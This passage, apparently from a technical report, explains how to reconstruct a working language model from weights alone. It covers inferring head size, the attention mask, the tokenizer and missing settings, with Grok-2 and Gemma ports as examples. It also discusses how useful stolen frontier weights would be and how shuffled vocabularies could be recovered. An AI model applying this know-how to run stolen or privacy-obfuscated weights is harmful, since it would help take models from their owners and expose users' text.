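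This agrees with a theorem in the same work. A pair distinguishes distances unambiguously only up to half a turn, after which larger distances start to look like smaller ones. If the relevant information lies within a distance $W$, the fastest pair that avoids this ambiguity has a speed of $\pi/W$, and it also separates the relevant distances most clearly. The fitted constant of 3.02 is close to $\pi$.

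This effect could greatly distort an analyst's estimate of training length. With blocks of 256 tokens, the fitted speed corresponds to about 530 tokens per full turn, so Shi and colleagues' formula would give a training length of about 380 tokens instead of 4,096. Ordinary text should cause less error because it contains dependencies at many distances, and longer texts usually contain longer ones. The risk is greater for specialized models, such as one trained on short, unrelated records packed into long sequences.

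Not every RoPE model has one clear band. Karypis and colleagues found that a single pair dominated the positional part of the attention scores in their LeRoPE models. That pair took about 2.2 times the training length to complete a full rotation. In matching models with ordinary RoPE, several pairs shared this role, each with a much smaller effect. The researchers measured average contributions to the attention score, not norms, so norm bands might still have been present.

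### Where one head ends and the next begins

As in the Mistral model, the shapes of Grok-2's attention matrices give only the number of heads multiplied by the head size. The 8,192 query rows and 1,024 key rows fit either 64 query heads and 8 key heads of size 128, or 128 query heads and 16 key heads of size 64. Size 128 is the better first guess, since Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B all use it. With the wrong size, the program would calculate the wrong number of attention patterns, each from the wrong coordinates.

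The length of per-head query and key gain vectors would give the head size, but Grok-2 has no such vectors, since its embedding, matrices and full-width gains account for its total parameter count. In models where one gain vector covers all heads, its values might still reveal the head boundaries by repeating from head to head.

The bands also help locate the head boundaries. Every head uses the same set of rotation speeds, so the bands should recur at regular intervals along the rows of the key matrix. Oka and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the band was at almost the same coordinate in all 32 query heads of the first layer, but its position varied slightly in the last layer. The first layer is therefore the best place to measure the interval.

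The interval can be half the head size, because a fully rotated head in the half-split layout has two bands, half a head apart. The possibilities for Grok-2's 1,024 key rows are as follows.

| Head size | Layout | Distance between bands | Number of bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | half-split | 64 | 16 |
| 128 | interleaved | 128 | 8 |
| 64 | half-split | 32 | 32 |
| 64 | interleaved | 64 | 16 |

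A distance of 64 fits both head sizes. The fine structure may help, since adjacent coordinates can share a rotation speed in an interleaved band but have different speeds in a half-split band. Partial rotation makes the boundaries clearer. In Phi-1, the bands around pair 12 should be at rows 12, 28, 76 and 92, with gaps of 16 and 48. The full pattern repeats every 64 rows, which is the correct head size.

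If the bands leave two possible head sizes, the analyst can check which query rows belong with which key rows. In Grok-2, for example, if the heads have size 128, key row 64 (counting from zero) is coordinate 64 of the first key head and belongs with query rows 64, 192 and so on up to 960. If the heads have size 64, the same key row is coordinate 0 of the second key head and belongs with query rows 512, 576 and so on up to 960.

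The angle between average queries and average keys could show which matching is right. In Phi-1, Jonasson found that most heads with large norms in the slow pairs had an angle $\varphi_m$ above or very close to the lower limit given earlier (4.17 radians for pair 12). Although the direction of a query or key within its plane is arbitrary, the angle between a matching query and key is not, so correct matches should have similar angles across heads and wrong matches should have scattered ones. This test extends Jonasson's result and may be less reliable in models with weaker bands. There are usually only two or three plausible head sizes, so comparing the loss of each is a practical final check.

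### Whether tokens can attend to later ones

The mask, the last part not stored in the checkpoint, limits a decoder's heads to the current and earlier tokens. Encoders such as BERT, which learn to fill in missing words, use the text on both sides. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, ICML 2025) shows that decoder and encoder training leave different patterns in the query–key product.

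Before rotation and scaling, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i M x_j^\top$, where $M = W_Q W_K^\top$. When token $j$ helps to predict token $i$, training changes $M$ by a multiple of $x_i^\top x_j$. When the model trains on text from both sides, token $i$ also helps to predict token $j$, which adds a multiple of $x_j^\top x_i$. The two multiples are approximately equal, so the total change is nearly symmetric. Next-token training lacks the second term, and Saponati and colleagues prove that the columns of $M$, which correspond to the token that a head attends to, are then more likely than the rows to develop very large norms.

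To test this on real models, they split each product into a symmetric part $M_s$ and an antisymmetric part $M_a$. Apart from a constant factor, their symmetry score is

$$\frac{\lVert M_s\rVert_F^2 - \lVert M_a\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}$$

Their directionality score is $(R-C)/(R+C)$, where $R$ is the sum of the row norms that are well above average and $C$ is the same sum for columns. A negative score means that large columns dominate. Both scores are about zero before training.

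The product of the query and key weight matrices was consistently more symmetric in encoders than in decoders, where it was more directional. The comparison included BERT, ModernBERT, GPT, Llama 3, Phi and Mistral models, as well as image and audio models. The same difference emerged gradually when Saponati and colleagues trained 12-layer models of both types from scratch. The product omits RoPE's rotation, so it describes the attention score only at distance zero, but the difference held in Llama 3, which uses RoPE.

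If a model has as many key heads as query heads, the analyst can run the test without knowing where the heads begin, because multiplying the complete query and key matrices gives the sum of the products of all heads. With grouped-query attention, the two matrices have different numbers of rows, so the analyst has to find the head boundaries first and repeat each key head for the query heads that share it.

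The directionality score may also help tell the query matrix from the key matrix when they have the same shape. Swapping them transposes $M$, which leaves the symmetry score unchanged but reverses the sign of the directionality score. In a decoder, the order that gives large columns is more likely to be right.

These scores reflect how a model was trained, so they may not identify the mask it needs now. A decoder later adapted to read in both directions might keep its directional weights. The scores also don't show whether some layers block distant tokens, as sliding-window models do. Comparing loss under different masks can help, but the usual measurement favors a bidirectional mask, because it gives the network access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. A fairer test is to give the network the beginning of a text and score only its prediction for the next token, which is not in the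 input under either mask.

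## Recovering the tokenizer from the embedding matrix

An analyst can answer many questions about a reconstruction by comparing losses on ordinary text, but only with a tokenizer that turns the text into the right token numbers. In *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), GPT-2's tokenizer converts "Hello world" into 15496 and 995. Without the tokenizer, the analyst can't tell which piece of text row 5,000 of the embedding matrix represents, and can't read the output when the network predicts token 5,000.

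Many developers reuse or extend an existing tokenizer, so the practical task is usually to recognize a known one.

### Clues in the number and pattern of rows

The number of rows is the easiest clue to check. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) lists the vocabulary sizes of about two dozen models. Some are distinctive, such as 151,646 for Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and 255,029 for Cohere's Command R. Others are slightly larger than the number of tokens in the original tokenizer. GPT-J and Phi-2 both use GPT-2's tokenizer, which has 50,257 tokens, but their listed sizes are 50,400 and 50,295. An analyst should therefore also consider tokenizers with slightly fewer tokens than the matrix has rows. A matching size doesn't prove that two tokenizers are the same. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B both have 32,000 tokens, but their vocabularies differ, and the GPT-NeoX tokenizer is the same size as GPT-2's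 but was trained on different text.

A round number such as Grok-2's 131,072 ($2^{17}$) is less informative, because developers often pad the matrix to a size that suits the hardware. Padding can also cause trouble. When llama.cpp's developers added support for Mamba, a language model without attention, perplexity was far too high for models whose vocabulary size was not round. Correcting the size in the file's metadata fixed the problem, though the reason was unclear, according to the commit message.

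Many tokenizers have a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, which lets them encode any character. UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, never uses 13 of these bytes, including the last eleven. In the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral vocabularies, many of the first 128 byte tokens are redundant because the same characters have ordinary tokens. So if a run of 256 rows has many untrained rows in its first half and eleven more at the end, it is probably a block of byte tokens in numerical order.

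Developers also reserve tokens for purposes such as marking the start of a text, often with spares for later use. Code in the training library MaxText numbers these special tokens directly after the ordinary vocabulary. Llama 3's total of 128,256 tokens fits this arrangement, with 128,000 ordinary tokens and 256 special ones. Land and Bartolo found that AI21's Jamba has 1,542 untrained special tokens and that the start-of-text marker is the only trained one. A single trained row in a long untrained block is therefore a good candidate for the start token. An untrained block may not be a reserve, though, since Command R has more than 1,400 emoji tokens that its tokenizer never produces.

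### Finding rows that training hardly touched

Untrained rows can also occur in the middle of the vocabulary. Developers usually build the tokenizer from a smaller sample of text than they use to train the model, and a string that is common in that sample may be rare or absent in the training data. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", from GPT-2's vocabulary. Such strings can make a model produce garbled or unrelated text, so researchers call them glitch tokens.

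Land and Bartolo use the weights in two ways to detect tokens that were absent from the training text. When the embedding and unembedding are separate, they look for embedding rows with a low norm. Apart from any weight decay, a row changes only when its token occurs in the training text, so the row of an absent token keeps its small initial values or shrinks towards zero.

The unembedding behaves differently, because every training step lowers the scores of all the incorrect tokens. Tokens that are never correct receive nearly the same updates and end up pointing in a similar direction. The analyst averages the rows of a set $T$ of tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as padding rows or the last eleven bytes, and measures each row's cosine distance from that average:

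$$u = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} U_i, \qquad c_i = 1 - \frac{U_i \cdot u}{\lVert U_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

Here $U_i$ is the unembedding row of token $i$, and a small $c_i$ suggests an under-trained token. This measure also works for tied embeddings.

For the open model OLMo v1.7 7B, Land and Bartolo could compare both measures with the number of times each token occurred in the first pass through the training data. The measures correlated strongly with these counts over the whole range of frequencies. They also prompted the model to repeat each token and counted a token as confirmed if its probability never reached 1%. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 met this standard, and testing only the most suspicious 2% found 175 of them. Unlike the prompts, the two measures don't require a working tokenizer.

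The embedding norm depends on how the developers applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use the unembedding instead. In Pythia and GPT-NeoX, weight decay affected only the rows in use, which left the norms of untrained rows low but not near zero.

Most later methods need more than the weights. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes GlitchHunter, which looks for dense clusters in a graph of the embeddings, and GlitchMiner, which searches for tokens that make the model's predictions most uncertain. GlitchProber uses attention patterns and other intermediate values, according to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025). *MUTANT* (2025) gets a cleaner reference set by adding dummy tokens that never occur in the training data, which only a model's developers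 can do.

Glitch tokens can help identify a tokenizer, because models that share a vocabulary often share them. Qwen1.5, StableLM2 and Llama 3 all build on OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer, and " ForCanBeConverted" is under-trained in all three. An analyst who suspects this family can look up the IDs of several such tokens and check whether their embedding rows are unusual. Land and Bartolo tried a similar test on Mistral AI's closed "medium" model by asking it to repeat strings. The model failed on strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which fits evidence from a leaked early version that it came from Llama 2 70B. A missing glitch token is weaker evidence, because the training data also affects which tokens are under-trained. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2 itself.

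### Testing a candidate tokenizer

A candidate tokenizer assigns a string to each row of the embedding matrix, and the quickest test is whether rows with similar embeddings have related strings. The nearest rows to " Tuesday" should include other weekdays. This test needs only the embedding matrix, so it can distinguish a wrong tokenizer from a wrong architecture. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) finds that embeddings match word meaning and grammar most closely about 15% of the way through training, so the test should work even on a model with little training.

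Very common tokens are poor test cases. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that attempts to reconstruct prompts from GPT-2's internal vectors failed most often on "the", the comma, " and" and " of". The rows for these tokens lie in a crowded region of the embedding matrix and point in almost the same direction.

Row norms correlate with token frequency, so they can also be used to test a candidate tokenizer. The analyst tokenizes a large sample of text with it, counts each token and compares the counts with the norms. Even the wrong tokenizer is likely to show some correlation, because many tokenizers assign IDs roughly from common to rare tokens. Comparing tokens with nearby IDs is therefore safer.

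If the network runs, loss is the strongest test of a proposed token order. A scrambled order feeds the network unrelated tokens in place of the real ones, so Grok-2's loss should be about 11.8 (the level of uniform guessing) or higher. The correct order should give a far lower loss.

Two candidate tokenizers that split text differently should be compared by total loss, not loss per token. Suppose one splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 3.0, and the other splits it into 150 tokens with an average loss of 2.2. The second has a lower loss per token, but its total loss is 330 instead of 300, so the passage has a lower probability under it. The test passage should also include text that the candidates tokenize differently. For example, Llama 3 adds 28,000 tokens to cl100k, and a short English passage might contain few or none of them.

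### If the row order is unknown

Someone may have shuffled the rows deliberately, for instance to hide a user's text from the company running the model. This is weak protection if there is a public model to compare against. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) reports that matching row norms to those in a public embedding table recovers almost every token if the embeddings are otherwise unchanged. *DeepInvert* (2026) finds that matching to a public embedding space can often identify shuffled rows.

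Without a related model, token frequency is the obvious starting point, though it identifies only the most common tokens. The row norms give a rough frequency ranking, and *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) finds that the largest and smallest singular directions of the unembedding mainly encode frequent tokens. Rarer tokens are too close in frequency for a rough ranking to separate. In ordinary text, frequency is roughly proportional to one over rank, so neighbouring tokens at rank $r$ differ in frequency by about $1/r$, which is 10% at rank 10 but only 0.01% at rank 10,000.

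In *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how little token frequency reveals. They shuffled a model's vocabulary and simulated an attacker who sees the shuffled token numbers in a user's medical texts and matches their frequencies to those in a known text collection.

| Attacker's text collection | Correct token in the top 10 | In the top 100 |
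|---|---|---|
| General | 0.14% | 1.01% |
| Medical | 0.43% | 3.83% |
| Another part of the user's dataset | 3.19% | 16.51% |

This attacker could count tokens in actual text. Frequencies estimated from row norms would be less accurate.

Geometry adds the distances between rows. If $D$ holds the distances in the shuffled matrix and $D'$ the distances between known words in some other set of embeddings, the analyst looks for the ordering $\pi$ that minimizes

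$$\sum_{i,j}\bigl(D_{ij} - D'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\bigr)^2$$

*It's a (Blind) Match!* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) used this type of matching, called quadratic assignment, to pair image embeddings with text embeddings without any known pairs. The method worked for many of the paper's test problems. But quadratic assignment is hard to solve at scale, and the embedding matrix for a vocabulary of Grok-2's size has about 8.6 billion pairs of rows.

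If the network runs, its output is better evidence, because it is ordinary language in a substitution cipher. *Decipherment-Aware Multilingual Learning in Jointly Trained Language Models* (2024) studied such ciphers with vocabularies of 2,000 tokens and found them harder to solve as the two bodies of text became less alike. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) trained a model to work out substituted characters from context. Given a story about a man's "zat" blowing off in the wind, the model narrowed "z" to b, c, h or m, and eventually to b. No one appears to have recovered the full row order of a large language model from embedding geometry and token frequency alone.

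### Conventions that change the token numbers

Even with the right vocabulary, a program can split text into the wrong tokens. A byte-pair encoding (BPE) tokenizer starts from small pieces and repeatedly merges neighbouring ones. Suppose the vocabulary contains "ab" and "bc". The text "abc" becomes "ab" and "c" if the first merge has priority, or "a" and "bc" if the second does. In llama.cpp's *llama-vocab.cpp*, BPE tokenizers choose the merge with the lowest rank. Tokenizers in the style of SentencePiece, a common tokenizer program, instead use a score stored with each token. Both results decode to "abc", so encoding a text and decoding it again would not reveal the mistake.

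The loss may not show it clearly either. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which *GlitchPatch* (2026) cites, reports that language models can handle text split in non-standard ways.

Spaces cause similar problems, because "the" and " the" usually have separate rows. For SentencePiece vocabularies, llama.cpp replaces every space with the character "▁" before looking up tokens, while GPT-2's vocabulary uses a different mark. With the wrong mark, the program misses every token that begins with a space and uses smaller pieces instead. llama.cpp also split Gemma's HTML tags and runs of spaces incorrectly for a time, and users had to convert their models again after the fix. Ordinary prose contains few of either, so a loss test on prose could easily have missed the error. Such faults were still being fixed in April 2026, when pwilkin submitted "Yet Another Tokenizer Fix" for Gemma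 4 in *vocab*, this time with tests.

Byte fallback, which uses byte tokens for characters outside the vocabulary, can fail with an error or silently. In the thread *Byte not found in vocab*, a user reported that a converted model would not load and gave that error. StarCoder2 has no token for the byte 0xF1, and Land and Bartolo found that its tokenizer silently replaces that byte with the end-of-text marker.

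### The cost of a missing start token

Some models expect a special token at the start of every text. Typing the token's name may not produce it. Mistral AI's control tokens, for example, exist only as numbers, according to the company's documentation. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that Llama and Mistral models use a start token and Qwen and Pythia models do not. They measured the loss with and without the token on texts of up to 64 tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports a more controlled test, which compared models of about 120 million parameters trained with different uses of the start token.

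| Model | Loss with start token | Loss without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.22 | 3.32 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.44 | 2.39 |
| Small model, token always first in training | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| Small model, token before each document | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Small model, no start token in training | 2.69 | 2.70 |

The loss in the fourth row is large because the model was trained with the same first token in every sequence and came to depend on it. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add must still put its weight somewhere, and the first token is often a harmless place for it. When a token was instead placed before each document, training sequences could also begin partway through a document, so the model probably learned to use whatever token came first. Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's slight improvement to training with sliding-window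 attention, in which later tokens cannot attend to the start of a long text.

An analyst could easily mistake a loss of 7.56 for a sign of an error in the architecture, so it is worth trying each special token at the start of the text before changing anything else. If the embedding and unembedding matrices are separate, a start token may also stand out because its embedding row is trained but its unembedding row looks unused, since the model reads the token but never has to predict it. Adding the token twice is harder to notice because it raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss only from 2.66 to 2.68.

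### Fixing Grok-2's vocabulary

Grok-2 came with a tokenizer, but llama.cpp's developers still needed several attempts to get its vocabulary working. xAI instructs users to load a separate tokenizer file and use the correct chat template. In *Grok-2 Tokenizer*, a version converted for Hugging Face's software, alvarobartt explains that the file is an export in the style of OpenAI's tiktoken library and that the serving program SGLang patches it as it loads.

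The llama.cpp commit log includes fixes for "invalid sequences" and for spaces in the vocabulary. The developers then added support for a community BPE vocabulary and later removed the SentencePiece version in favour of it. They also found that their code applied the embedding multiplier, a constant that scales the embeddings, twice. The developers did not explain the fixes in the log, but the invalid sequences were probably tokens that contain only part of a character's UTF-8 bytes and therefore cannot be stored as ordinary text. Replacing SentencePiece with BPE would have changed how the program chooses merges.

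alvarobartt also gives a test sentence, which includes the question "What is Deep Learning?", and its nine expected token numbers. They offer a glimpse of the vocabulary's layout. The colon is apparently token 186 and the question mark token 191, each exactly 128 more than the character's byte value. This would fit 128 reserved tokens followed by the 256 bytes in order. The marker that separates messages appears to be token 1, among the reserved tokens, and the double line break token 417, soon after the byte block would end at 383.

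Comparing token IDs can catch a wrong merge order or space marker that decoding would hide. But the test sentence contains no digits, accented letters or runs of spaces, so a program could reproduce all nine IDs and still split other texts incorrectly.

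## Settings that are not stored as weights, and how to test for them

An analyst with a working tokenizer can measure loss on ordinary text and use it to work out the settings still missing from a reconstruction. Most are numbers and functions that the original code supplied. The head size and RoPE's base leave traces in the query and key weights, but the settings below often leave none, and a wrong value rarely causes an error message.

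| Setting | Common choices | Likely effect of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | SiLU, GELU, ReLU | clear rise in loss, except between two versions of GELU |
| Normalization $\varepsilon$ | $10^{-5}$, $10^{-6}$ | negligible unless the vector is very small |
| Attention scale | $1/\sqrt{d_h}$, other constants | slight if a few percent off, severe if many times off |
| Cap on scores | none, 30, 50 | slight unless scores are large |
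| Embedding multiplier | 1, square root of the width | severe, but one can fold it into an untied embedding |
| Multiplier on a layer's output | 1, $1/\sqrt2$, 0.1 | almost none if a normalization follows, otherwise possibly severe |
| Experts per token | 1, 2, 4, 8 | worse predictions, by an amount that depends on the model |
| Router normalization | softmax or sigmoid, rescaled or not | depends on what the experts' output is added to |
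| Sliding-window pattern | none, every second layer, five layers in six | none on texts shorter than the window |
| Passes through the layers | 1, occasionally 2 | probably severe |

### Multipliers that normalization cancels

Suppose a program multiplies a vector $z$ by a positive constant $c$ just before RMSNorm. If $m$ is the mean square of $z$, the result before the gain is

$$\frac{cz}{\sqrt{c^2m+\varepsilon}} = \frac{z}{\sqrt{m+\varepsilon/c^2}}$$

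The constant changes only the effective size of $\varepsilon$. Grok-2 multiplies the sum of its shared MLP and expert outputs by $1/\sqrt2$, and omitting this factor is exactly equivalent to halving $\varepsilon$ at that step. The factor also appears in Debian's *grok.cpp*, a packaged copy of llama.cpp's Grok code. It is presumably there because the sum of two unrelated vectors of equal length is $\sqrt2$ times as long as either one. Applying it to only one of the two outputs would be a real error, because it would change their balance.

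A misread setting can go unnoticed for the same reason. Grok-1 has a constant called "attn_output_multiplier". According to *grok transformer*, which documents xAI's code, it multiplies the attention scores. vLLM instead divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$ and then applies the constant to the attention layer's output. vLLM's default value for it, 0.0884, is $1/\sqrt{128}$, the usual attention scale for heads of size 128, so the reading in *grok transformer* is almost certainly right. vLLM's version still works because a normalization follows the attention layer, but it makes the effective $\varepsilon$ 128 times larger. With an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-5}$ and an output whose mean square is 0.01, the normalized vector would be about 6% too short.

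Router settings are less predictable. After choosing the experts for a token, some programs rescale the experts' weights to sum to one. For example, rescaling turns weights of 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.625 and 0.375, which makes the experts' combined output 1.25 times as large. In Grok-1, the next normalization cancels this increase. Grok-2 adds the shared MLP's output before that normalization, so rescaling would make the experts count for 25% more relative to the shared MLP. A configuration file for a GLM-4 model, *Upload config.json with huggingface_hub*, specifies rescaled weights, an extra factor of 2.5, and sigmoid scores instead of softmax.

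### Errors too small to notice

Google's Gemma models show that the head size does not determine the attention scale. llama.cpp's developers originally divided Gemma 2 9B's scores by $\sqrt{224}$, where 224 is the width divided by the number of heads. After Google corrected its own code, Gerganov and Han (2024) noted in *llama : fix Gemma-2 Query scaling factors* that the right number was 256, the actual head size. The scores had been about 7% too large, and the conversion program had a "sanity check" that would have rejected the right value. The 27B model does use the width divided by the number of heads, but llama.cpp later applied the head-size rule to it by mistake, until *gemma : more consistent attention scaling for v2 and v3* restored the right one. Gemma 3n follows neither rule and has a scale of 1, according to RyanMullins, so for a head of 256 coordinates the usual formula would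 make the scores 16 times too small.

A 7% error in the attention scale is hard to see because, near the end of training, the loss should be almost flat around the right scale. Multiplying a head's scores by a constant has the same effect as multiplying its query matrix by that constant, and training could have made that change if it had reduced the loss. Trying a range of scales therefore gives only an approximate value, and the analyst still has to choose between nearby formulas.

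Caps cause a similar problem. The *gemma 2 report* gives the usual formula, which replaces a score $a$ with $s\tanh(a/s)$, where $s$ is the cap. With a cap of 30, a score of 5 becomes 4.95, while a score of 60 becomes 28.9, so a missing cap matters mainly in heads with very large scores. One version of the Grok-1 code calculated the capped attention scores but assigned them to a variable it never used, and continued with the uncapped scores. keyfan, in *Fix typo in modeling_grok*, corrected this by changing one word. kitaekatt (2025), in *[GGUF] Add attn_logit_softcapping to Gemma2/Gemma3 config mapping*, reported that Hugging Face's software ignored a cap stored in the file and used a default value.

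The activation function is easier to identify, although close variants are harder to distinguish. For an input of 1, GELU gives 0.8413, SiLU gives 0.7311 and ReLU gives 1, but a common approximation of GELU gives 0.8412. Daniel and Michael (2024) found in *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* that Hugging Face's code used exact GELU for Gemma when it should have used the approximation. AI Engineer, reporting on a talk by Daniel Han, notes that exact GELU is wrong for those weights even though it is more accurate.

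Even rounding can be a setting. Gemma's code multiplies the embeddings by the square root of the width, which is 55.4256 for a width of 3,072, but Daniel and Michael noticed that the number format rounds this to 55.5. Developers still disagree about how much such details matter. In April 2026, pwilkin suggested that Gemma 4 might need a rounded scale, since people kept reporting poor output. Another llama.cpp developer replied that a model sensitive to such a small difference would break from almost anything.

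### How useful the weights are without their settings

The forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* concerns an unreleased frontier model. The respondent who proposed testing activation functions by trial was fairly optimistic about identifying the individual parts, but thought that a frontier model probably has too many tensors for pure brute force. Another guessed that the work could take from "many person-months" to "millions of person-years", depending on how many new ideas the model contained, and added that getting Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort even with a paper and a faulty implementation to start from. The respondents also noted that anyone able to steal the weights could probably steal some of the code.

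The disagreement depends mostly on whether the analyst's list of candidates includes everything the model does. With ten settings and four candidates for each, testing one setting at a time takes about 40 runs, and testing every combination takes about a million. More runs won't find an operation that nobody has thought of. Gemma is weak evidence for the pessimistic side, because Daniel and Michael compiled their list of eight problems in about a week, although they had several official implementations to compare.

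Volunteers who tried to run Gemini Nano outside Google's software had no such reference. In *Oh man*, a Hugging Face thread started by BoscoTheDog, one of them offered a script for converting the compiled weights to ordinary tensors. It took more than two hours and ran out of memory while saving. Another put the converted weights into the architecture of the first Gemma model. Someone asked why not Gemma 2 and was told that the difference probably wouldn't matter much. The resulting files did not work, and the volunteers gave up, deciding it would be easier to write support for Gemini Nano's own architecture.

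The volunteers' failure doesn't show that Gemma was the wrong starting point, because the original weights had roughly four bits each and the conversion could have been faulty. They posted no test that separated a conversion error from an architecture error. Before building anything larger, they could have compared one converted layer with the same layer in the compiled model, using the same input. *Sharing a Swift port of Gemma 4 for mlx-swift-lm* describes a more informative failure. Gemma 4's weights would not load into Gemma 3's code because the structures differed, so the new model clearly needed its own code.

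### Testing candidates by loss

The first step is to list plausible values for each setting, starting with those used by known models with similar names or shapes. Many constants are simple functions of the tensor sizes. Grok-2 multiplies its embeddings by 90.51, the square root of its width, 8,192. vLLM's default multiplier, 78.38, is the square root of Grok-1's width, 6,144. Other parts of the checkpoint can make some candidates more likely. For example, Gemma 3 replaced caps on attention scores with normalized queries and keys, according to Google's *Gemma explained*. Query and key gains in a checkpoint are therefore a reason to try the uncapped version first.

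The analyst then runs every candidate on the same text and compares the losses token by token. This removes most of the noise, since a surprising word is surprising under every candidate. Comparing averages from different texts would require far more data. Suppose the differences between two candidates have a standard deviation of 0.2 per token. Over 10,000 tokens, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.002, so a difference of 0.01 would be easy to detect. The true error is somewhat larger because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

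It is best to change one setting at a time, starting with those that could do the most damage if wrong, such as the embedding multiplier. But if two settings are badly wrong, correcting one may leave the loss close to the level of guessing, so a change that doesn't help may still be correct. The analyst may need to try pairs of changes, and should retest rejected values once the loss has fallen.

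Testing which layers use a sliding attention window requires text longer than the window, because on shorter text every possible pattern of layers gives the same output. Gemma 2 alternates local layers, which see only the last 4,096 tokens, with global layers, which see the whole text. Gemma 4 has five local layers for every global one, with a window of 1,024 tokens (Raschka, *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*). Gemma 4's tensor shapes reveal the pattern, because its local layers have 16 key–value heads and its global layers have four, but Gemma 2's local and global layers differ only in the mask. The window size can also be slightly wrong. AI Engineer mentions a correction to Phi-3's window from 2,047 to 2,048 tokens, which would make no difference to any text of up to 2,047 tokens.

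Rounding can also cause errors that appear only at long range. Daniel and Michael found code that stored positions in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that represents whole numbers up to 256 exactly but rounds many larger ones. Positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192, so RoPE encoded them identically. Plotting average loss against position would help reveal such errors, especially if the loss rises suddenly at a likely window size.

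Rarely used paths through the network also need their own test texts. Grok-2 has 512 routed experts, eight in each of 64 layers, and some may respond mainly to code or particular languages. If an expert handles 1% of tokens and a fault raises the loss on those tokens by 0.5, the overall average rises by only 0.005. Recording which experts each token uses and comparing the loss on each expert's tokens is more informative.

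Developers often check a new implementation by comparing its intermediate values with those of a trusted one. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this practice unreliable because rounding makes even correct programs differ slightly. The paper's tool, Scalify, checks whether two programs' operation graphs are mathematically equivalent. It found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's software and located 17 of 19 known ones. Scalify needs a correct graph for comparison, so it could help someone who has a compiled model but not someone who has only a checkpoint.

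### The Grok-2 port

The commit log for llama.cpp's Grok-2 port, pull request 15539, shows how several faults can hide one another. Besides fixing the vocabulary, the developers corrected the normalization tensor mapping, renamed one tensor from "layer_out_norm" to "ffn_post_norm", and then had to make sure the program mapped it. Each block has four gain vectors of length 8,192, so a program can swap them without causing a shape error. If every block uses the same mapping, there are only 24 possibilities, few enough to test them all by loss. The total parameter count, 269.5 billion, is the same for every mapping, so it can't be used to find the right one.

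Later entries include "correct residual moe (still not working)", which refers to the combination of the shared MLP and the experts. The developers did not record what was wrong. A missing $1/\sqrt2$ is unlikely to be the cause, because it would have had almost no effect.

Two entries later, the developers fixed the embedding multiplier, which the code had been applying twice, so the embeddings were 8,192 times their stored size instead of 90.51 times. This would hardly affect the first attention layer, which normalizes its input. But the code adds each layer's output to the unnormalized residual stream, and Grok-2's output normalizations keep those outputs at their usual size. The layers would barely change the stream's direction if the embedding were 90 times too long, and the predictions would depend mostly on the current token. This could explain why the model still didn't work after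 the developers had corrected the combination of MLP and experts.

The port may still be incomplete for long texts. The llama.cpp developers added a Grok-2 setting called "attn_temperature_len", with a value of 1,024, to the file's metadata. The name suggests an adjustment to attention scores beyond 1,024 tokens. Neither vLLM's attention code nor the block code in Debian's copy uses it. If the original model does use it, a loss test on short passages would not reveal the omission.

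### Fluent text from a faulty model

Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, describes a fault that is harder to notice. Nanbeige4.2-3B is a small language model that uses RoPE, with fixed rotation speeds that the program calculates instead of reading from the checkpoint. In the released code, loading the model set all of these speeds to zero, and nothing restored them before the first run. Without rotation, attention could not use the distance between tokens. The model still wrote fluent sentences, but the text was incoherent in ways that depended on word order.

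Halloran found four other bugs in the same release, all of which caused error messages or crashes. The zeroed speeds did the most damage but raised no error. An analyst could detect this fault by printing the speeds, or by reordering the earlier tokens in a prompt and checking whether the first layer's output for the last token changes. Without rotation, that output is a weighted average whose weights depend only on which tokens are present, so reordering them changes it only by rounding error. The final prediction is a less reliable test because the mask gives later layers some information about order.

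Some errors leave the generated text unchanged. Grok-2 multiplies its final scores by 0.5 and then caps them at 50. Both steps preserve the ranking of the tokens, so a program that always picks the highest-scoring token would write the same text without them, but the probabilities would be wrong. Ignoring the cap, if two scores are 4 apart before the multiplier, the correct odds are about 7 to 1, but without the multiplier they are about 55 to 1. Measuring the loss would reveal the difference.

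Incoherent text is not a reliable sign of a wrong architecture either, because badly formatted prompts can also cause it. In the Swift port of Gemma 4, the prompt-formatting software silently corrupted the prompts, and the model produced nonsense. Nanbeige is sensitive to much smaller changes. Its prompt template inserts default instructions for using tools unless the user supplies a system message. Halloran found that supplying the same instructions by hand broke responses that required several tool calls, because the template then added two line breaks. Requests that needed only one call still worked without a custom system message, so a short trial could easily have missed the problem.

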